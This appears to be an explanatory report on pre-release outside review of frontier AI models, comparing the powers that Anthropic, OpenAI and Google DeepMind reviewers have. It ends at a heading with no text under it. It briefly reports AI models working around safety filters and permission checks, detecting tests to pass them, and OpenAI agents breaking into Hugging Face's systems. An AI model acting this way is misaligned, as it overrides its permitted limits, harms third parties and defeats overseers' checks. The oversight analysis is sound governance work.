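# Outside review before a frontier AI model is released: can reviewers delay the release or only record disagreement?

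## How a frontier model gets released and where outside review comes in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few companies can build one; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a new model, they often invite outsiders to test it or to check their assessment of its risks. An external reviewer is any outside person or organisation, private or governmental, that does either of these. Reviewers concentrate on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and models that act against the intentions of the people running them. They work mostly under voluntary agreements, and the developer normally decides whether to release the model.

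### From training to launch

A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Readers can follow one model through most of the stages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September.

Training comes in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of material, in this case public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. During training, the company saves versions of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). It also keeps a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards and will answer requests that the public version should refuse.

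Which checkpoint outside reviewers receive matters a good deal, because those who test an early version have to infer that their findings apply to the final model. The biology experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic generally worked with an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic considered that checkpoint representative of the final model, and it may well have been, but this is an inference.

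By this time, the company that made the model is often already using it internally. This use, called internal deployment, often begins before any public release. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, dates that model's first internal use to 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. Internal use produces evidence for the release decision. For example, in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. Internal use also carries risks, and a review timed to the public launch comes too late to address them.

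Developers run safety tests during and after training. These include automated tests, uplift trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, and red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of the model. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark at which Anthropic treats a result as notable. On a task to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Biology experts gave it a median uplift rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

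Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty". A reviewer could accept every score and still dispute the conclusion, which is one reason why running tests and reviewing arguments are separate jobs.

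The results then go into a written risk assessment, which Anthropic divides between two publications. Its Risk Report is a public assessment of the risks of all its models, published every three to six months rather than with each release. The system card states how a new model changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report. The August 2026 Risk Report covered the company's models and actions as of 15 July, about seven weeks before the system card for Mythos 5.1. A review of a Risk Report need not coincide with any launch. The evaluation nonprofit METR lists its two reviews of sections of the August report under 20 October and 5 November in *Updates*, its dated list of publications.

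Anthropic bases its final view of a model's risk on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, and on the trend across earlier checkpoints. The launch decision that follows is rarely a simple yes or no. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with extra safeguards and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones. A developer that takes a reviewer's objection seriously can therefore postpone the release, narrow the audience, or add a safeguard.

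### Release gates and advisory reviews

A release gate is a point at which a model may not go to users until a stated condition is met or a named person approves. Most of the gates that developers have described publicly come from their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to train, use or release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a framework, and nine of the frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's, for example, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

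Gates of this kind can delay a launch. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's framework, and that this had prompted OpenAI to slow the release. The version OpenAI deployed refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, and business customers get access only after an administrator switches it on. But OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that the restrictions were enough.

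Other release checks require a decision-maker's approval. In October 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first model to meet it. As OpenAI's commercial partner, Microsoft was not a disinterested outsider, but the arrangement shows that a developer can share the power of approval with another organisation.

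Most outside review instead informs the person who approves the release. Anthropic writes in its system card that external testers' input "contributes to" its risk determinations and launch decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform deployment decisions.

Suppose a reviewer finds, two days before a planned launch, that a simple attack defeats a model's safeguards against misuse in biology. If the launch needs the reviewer's approval, the developer has to fix the problem, change the reviewer's mind or wait. If the review is advisory, an executive who reads the finding may decide to delay the launch, but the review does not oblige anyone to do so.

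A release gate may require an outside test without requiring the reviewer to be satisfied. The developer must then wait for the test but can launch against the reviewer's advice.

### What outside reviewers do

The most familiar job for outside reviewers is testing a model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

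Testing produces new evidence, and a specialist may think of attacks that the developer missed. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

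A reviewer can instead examine the developer's own risk assessment and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusion, often with the help of unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an early case, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. This approach makes particular sense when an outsider could not repeat the developer's work. While preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure to do that, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise its methods and results. It changed the process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

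Such a review can end in disagreement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* stated that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was disputing whether Anthropic had shown the models to be safe in this respect, which is a narrower objection than saying they were dangerous.

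An auditor, by contrast, checks whether the developer followed its safety framework, including whether it ran the promised tests on time, had the required safeguards in place, and got sign-off from the right person. A developer could fail the audit even if its model turned out to be harmless. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include something on accountability, though this covers internal as well as external oversight.

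Public examples of a full compliance audit are hard to find. METR's list, which runs from 2023 to November 2026, includes model evaluations and reviews of risk reports but no audit of whether a company followed its framework. The closest entries are two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which staff attacked the company's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found new vulnerabilities. These exercises tested whether a safeguard worked, not whether the company had kept its promises.

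### Who the reviewers are

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR reports. These names recur most often:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents; it lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free model access from them.
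- Apollo Research's *Scheming research* covers strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates models for safety risks and, under its current agreement with OpenAI, looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended).
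- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's tester, and it evaluates cyber, chemical-biological and other capabilities that bear on national security.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both government bodies as voluntary. The work done under them is separate from anything governments can compel.

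### From informal pilots to formal agreements

Outside testing of frontier models before release began informally. In 2023 OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had access to the version OpenAI launched, which was more capable in some relevant ways. In December 2023 the team became an independent organisation, METR.

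In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post online by November 2024, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude in these pilots and was not providing meaningful oversight. Many observers had overestimated the pilots. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected the findings to inform deployment decisions.

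The situation has since changed, so the post should not be quoted as METR's present position. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Its members are embedded evaluators, external reviewers who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that there were six of them, with company hardware and office space.

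OpenAI followed in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists its partners as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Commentators dispute how embedded these reviewers are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI limits their access and often approves the individual researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

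Better access helps a reviewer find a problem earlier and describe it more exactly, but it does not determine what the developer must do about it. After METR objected to the February Risk Report, it expected Anthropic to update the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review (METR, 2026). Revising the document may be an adequate response to a weak argument in a periodic report, but it would do little for the users of a model due to launch the next morning.

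A developer and a reviewer could agree in advance on what must happen before launch if the reviewer objects. The agreement could include a delay path, a written procedure under which an objection postpones the launch for a defined time. Or it could require a disagreement record, meaning that the two publish the objection and the developer's answer before the model is released. Without a term like these, the reviewer can only try to persuade the developer. For anyone who designs an outside review, negotiates its terms or judges whether it worked, the main question is whether an objection requires any action before launch.

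## What company policies and contracts let reviewers do now

A developer's public safety framework and its contract with an outside reviewer determine what the reviewer can do about a release. The framework establishes who approves a launch and when the company will bring in outsiders. The contract covers access, scope and publication, and the parties usually keep most of it private. To find out whether an objection could delay a launch, a reader can check both documents for who decides on release, when outside review is required, who picks the reviewer, and what happens if the reviewer objects.

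### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. Afterwards, they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

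Anthropic might find that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, but argue that its own models add little to that risk because competitors offer something similar. It calls this marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The extra approval depends on the kind of argument used, not on how dangerous the models are, so the two officers could still approve the report themselves if they justified a high risk by the models' benefits alone.

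Under its policy, Anthropic will "work toward" comprehensive public review of its Risk Reports. It firmly commits to a full review by at least one outside reviewer only when a report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted".

The first condition, that a model be highly capable, is met only if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That could happen if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up so much that one year brings what would previously have taken two, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. In the policy's example, a field that had been improving ninefold each year would have to improve about 81-fold in a year. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count AI tools that only keep progress from slowing.

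A report meets the second condition if its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. The policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board "or" the Trust decide whether this is the case, so apparently any one of them can do so.

These conditions leave a large gap in compulsory review. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not trigger it unless the model also crosses the research threshold. A highly capable model does not trigger it either if Anthropic publishes the report nearly in full, presumably because anyone could then review it. Anthropic also judges whether a model has crossed the research threshold. METR disputed the February report's section on automated research, partly because it thought a survey of how people used the models was poor evidence about the overall risk,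 given the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The obligation also applies to Risk Reports, which do not accompany every release. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between two reports, it must publish its own analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require outside review of that analysis. The policy also does not require outside testing in every case, since Risk Reports cover evaluations conducted internally and by external parties "as appropriate".

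The Trust can partly close this gap. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report or any section of one. Anthropic must then arrange the review, which may be private. The same revision requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers, whom Anthropic selects for expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest, in consultation with the board. The Trust could therefore support a reviewer whom management would rather avoid. However, except under the marginal-risk procedure, the policy does not let the Trust delay a release while a review it requested is under way.

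If a reviewer objects, the objection becomes public, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to answer it, revise its assessment or wait. Anthropic may also have made its decision before the reviewer comments. The board and the Trust normally receive the report once the two officers have approved it. The reviewer gets it within a week of them, and Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. The company usually seeks informal feedback from trusted outsiders while drafting a report, and it would like eventually to complete full reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report. It calls the practice an experiment and hopes that reviewers' judgements will carry weight with the public and its own employees.

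Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in some cases. For example, if it has clear evidence that it alone has a highly capable model or soon will, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is clear and the argument is strong. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. It will not commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

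About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Those changes strengthened outside review, but a later one could weaken it, so a reviewer who needs a lasting right should get it into a contract.

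### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs before deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. An outside reviewer's findings are one step further from the decision than the advisory group's recommendations.

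OpenAI also decides when to bring in outside testers. If it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". The company can therefore go without an outside test if it sees no need for one or finds that no suitable tester can do the work in time. OpenAI picks the tester, and the framework sets no consequence for a bad result, which becomes part of the evidence for the people who decide on release.

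OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out its procedures under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A reviewer negotiating with OpenAI should read the two frameworks together.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, is the most promising place to take an objection because on paper it can delay a release. That September, OpenAI reported that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, and that they had authority to delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns. In a later progress report, OpenAI (2025) again described the committee as overseeing major model releases.

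Some outsiders doubt that the committee really has this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The group still considers the committee a critical responsibility that OpenAI's nonprofit kept, because the committee's members owe their duty solely to the organisation's mission and not to shareholders. The framework does not require the committee to hear an outsider's objection before a launch, or to act on one.

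### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, its developers write a safety case, a structured argument that their safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate.

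This is a release gate, but Google's own people operate it. The framework does not make outside review a condition of release, so it needs no rules on who picks a reviewer or what an objection would do. Google aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and it may share information with other outside organisations. To delay the release, anyone who received such a warning would have to persuade Google or use a power they held outside the framework.

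### The September pledges and the White House accord

In July 2026, when the frameworks were all in place, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident put outside review at the centre of public debate. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones, the three initially spent two days on site, and eventually six days over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Many people concluded that short visits were not enough.

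On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow how fast models advance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that day by pledging that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Both pledges concerned what evaluators could see, and neither chief executive is on record as offering them a say over launches.

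The White House accord followed later that month. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord's main advantage over the promises by Amodei and Altman is that it covers companies that have made no public pledge of their own. But a company can work with an independent evaluator, as the accord requires, and still choose the evaluator, define a narrow task and launch before the evaluation is finished.

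The details were left to negotiation. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this time because early publication could help attackers. It delays the report but not the model's release. In October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

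### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. The six METR staff members can use internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural information after an internal check when the matter is important enough. METR keeps the team separate from its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

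METR's scope is unusually broad. It may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and is not limited to a single model or test. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Its public account of the arrangement gives no end date.

METR is so far the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

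Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators must have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Authority over a release is not one of these conditions. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One relevant difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can tell Anthropic, and eventually the public, that a model is not ready, but under the published terms Anthropic can release it anyway.

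### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four agreements differ considerably in scope and length. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they could catch problems that a review just before launch would find too late, but OpenAI has not made any particular release wait for their results.

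Apollo Research has the longest stated engagement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control it. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could detect it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them. Apollo plans two public reports.

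METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results). METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in outline on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not yet settled its scope. METR's position is thus much weaker at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It seems to be improving, since METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post it published.

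The most detailed public terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, as well as selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

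Transluce can also escalate a dispute about access, redactions or other conditions from its contact at OpenAI to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee, which has the stated authority to delay a release, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including results on internal-only models that the public will not see. But the terms do not require the committee to consider the findings before any launch or to respond to them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

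Goodfire's agreement is the vaguest. The company's researchers will use its own analysis tools to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to a review in which outsiders could contradict the developer.

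### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

Most critics measured these agreements against Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx argues that such conversations matter because employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing.

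Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, when Altman had already promised far more. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

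OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to the most important safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, and takes OpenAI's silence about Altman's pledge as a sign that the company is backing away from that pledge.

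The critics are right about access. Transluce has good reason to value the arrangement, yet it writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI may still give it comparable access later, since it calls this a first phase.

### Reviewers' powers at each company

The table lists the powers that outside reviewers have under the three frameworks and the published terms of the autumn agreements. Where an entry is "None disclosed", a private contract may still grant powers.

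| Company | Comment on the risk assessment | Publish findings | Reach the board | Delay a release | Veto a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but full review is compulsory only in narrow cases or at the Trust's request | METR can, subject to narrow redactions; SecureBio needs approval | No direct route disclosed; the Trust can request a review | None disclosed | None disclosed |
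| OpenAI | Yes, within each agreed scope | Apollo and Transluce can, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Transluce can, through the Safety and Security Committee | None disclosed for reviewers; the committee has stated authority to delay | None disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | At the company's discretion | No general right in the framework | No route in the framework | None disclosed | None disclosed |

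## Choosing how much authority a reviewer should have

Under the published terms, no private reviewer can delay a release at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but a developer and a reviewer can agree to give the reviewer more authority. Their options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are private comment, published comment, direct access to the board, a right to a written answer, a time-limited delay and a veto. One contract can combine several. The stronger powers place a greater burden on the developer, and a reviewer needs better evidence to use them responsibly.

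### Six powers, from private comment to veto

A reviewer with a right of private comment reports its findings in confidence, and the developer decides what to do about them. This can be enough when a problem is easy to fix. In March 2026, during its first exercise inside Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some of the company's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in under 24 hours. But the exercise seems to have had no formal process for pressing an objection, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). If Anthropic had refused to fix the bug, METR would have had to rely on publicity.

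At this level, the developer's main burden is giving reviewers the access they need before they can comment on anything. Staff have to find documents and answer questions, and each outsider with access adds to the risk that secrets will leak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In August 2026 METR disclosed two incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

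The reviewer also needs a contact who can act on its findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for the company's response. Otherwise the team whose work the reviewer criticises may never pass the findings on. A senior employee may still play down a finding that would be expensive to fix, or lack the standing to persuade the chief executive.

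Publishing a reviewer's comments lets customers, governments and the company's own staff react to a finding, but the developer risks embarrassment, lawsuits and the exposure of a weakness that attackers could use. The reviewer needs editorial control, meaning it decides what its report says and the developer can remove only narrow categories of confidential detail. Practice varies a good deal, even for a single reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms.

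Negotiators should watch for an exit clause, which Charnock and colleagues describe as a possible way to persuade reluctant companies to take part. It lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public is told that a review took place and what it covered. A developer would be most tempted to use the clause on a report that argued against a launch.

Publishing a review is more useful if the reviewer can keep publishing after the developer responds. METR released both its original review of Anthropic's February Risk Report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. It also promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinions. Without such follow-up, readers cannot easily tell whether a revision addressed the criticism.

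A reviewer with direct access to the board can raise concerns without going through management. Executives then lose control over what the directors hear, and the directors have to spend time on a technical dispute. The access is useful only if the directors are independent of management and have the authority to act. The contract also has to specify which concerns are serious enough to take to the board, which Charnock and colleagues leave open. After a short visit, a reviewer may not even know whether management has fixed the problem. The board also can't do much about a launch if its next meeting is a month afterward.

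If the reviewer has a right to a written answer, the developer must say which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish these answers with a plan and a timetable, and then report on their progress. Answering takes staff time and creates a record of what the company knew, which critics or courts might later use against it. The reviewer has to make recommendations specific enough to accept or reject. A developer can easily agree to "take biological misuse more seriously" without changing anything, but it would have to give a clear answer to a request to rerun a particular test on the final checkpoint. The proposal from Charnock and colleagues does not tie the answer to a launch, so a developer could release the model first and answer later.

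Under a time-limited delay, an objection postpones the launch for an agreed period, say ten working days, after which a named person or body decides whether to go ahead. The developer loses sales and perhaps some of its lead over a competitor, but it knows in advance how long the delay can last. To use the power well, the reviewer needs a near-final checkpoint early enough to find problems before the launch date, and staff who can retest a fix within the period. The reviewer only has to show that an important question remains open and that the developer could make progress on it during the delay, without having to prove that the release would cause harm.

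A veto keeps the model off the market until the reviewer agrees to its release, so the developer could lose a product that took years and billions of dollars to build. The reviewer needs an agreed standard of acceptable risk, because its decisions would otherwise be arbitrary, and it needs to know enough about the whole company to apply that standard. It also needs protection from lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of liability. That observation is about ordinary audits, and a reviewer who could keep a product from being released would have more reason to fear being sued. The paper recommends a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice.

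### What the design literature recommends

Homewood and colleagues ask what should happen when a reviewer finds that a company has not followed its own safety framework. The company could carry on, delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Those actions might include training a model, using it internally, deploying it to the public or releasing its weights. The company names the actions, and any key areas, before the review begins.

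Suppose a company lists public deployment as an action it would delay, and one of its listed key areas is its procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A reviewer then finds that the company skipped part of this procedure. The company would have to hold the model back until it had completed the missing steps. But it could avoid the delay by disputing the finding, because Homewood and colleagues let the company choose which findings it agrees with.

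Even the most demanding package in their paper, "comprehensive", makes delays depend only on key areas and schedules reviews once a year rather than before each launch. They think companies would probably resist reviews tied to a release, and they warn that a company in a hurry to resume might make inadequate fixes. A compliance review also doesn't help a reviewer who thinks the framework itself is too weak, since a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

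Brundage and colleagues focus more on how far outsiders can trust an audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough and very uncertain estimates of what each would cost. In the table below, an API is an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model.

| Level | Length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mainly through an API, with limited internal information | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
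| AAL-2 | Several months at least | Key systems, internal documents and staff interviews; the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

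"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult to achieve at the time, and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not authority over a release. An AAL-3 auditor could watch a company decide to launch a model and examine every document behind the decision, yet have no power to change it. The levels still help in choosing a reviewer's authority, because they indicate how much a reviewer would have to know before approving a model. A few weeks of testing through an API cannot establish that a model is safe, but it can support an objection, since a single working attack proves that a safeguard can fail. So a right to object to specific problems suits the reviews companies can commission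 today better than a requirement to certify the model.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways for audits to have consequences without giving auditors a veto. For example, governments could require an audit before buying AI services for health or defence, and insurers could require one before covering a developer. At higher levels, a certificate would lapse when the company made a material change to its systems. A developer that wanted the contract or the insurance would have a reason to satisfy the auditor, but it could still release the model to everyone else.

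The proposal by Charnock and colleagues is the closest to the embedded arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have now begun. They consider four ways to handle a serious finding: no formal escalation, or escalation to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent oversight body such as the board, or to a government body. For now, they recommend starting with the senior employee and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board. As embedded assessments mature, they would add a government body as a backstop for cases where the company's own governance has failed. A government may be able to investigate the company or compel it to fix the problem, so they expect that developers might be less willing to host evaluators who can escalate to one.

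None of the three papers recommends letting a private reviewer stop a release. Homewood and colleagues come closest, but in their scheme the company binds itself on terms it chooses. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not ask for a veto, even though its many authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that might hold one.

### The case for binding power

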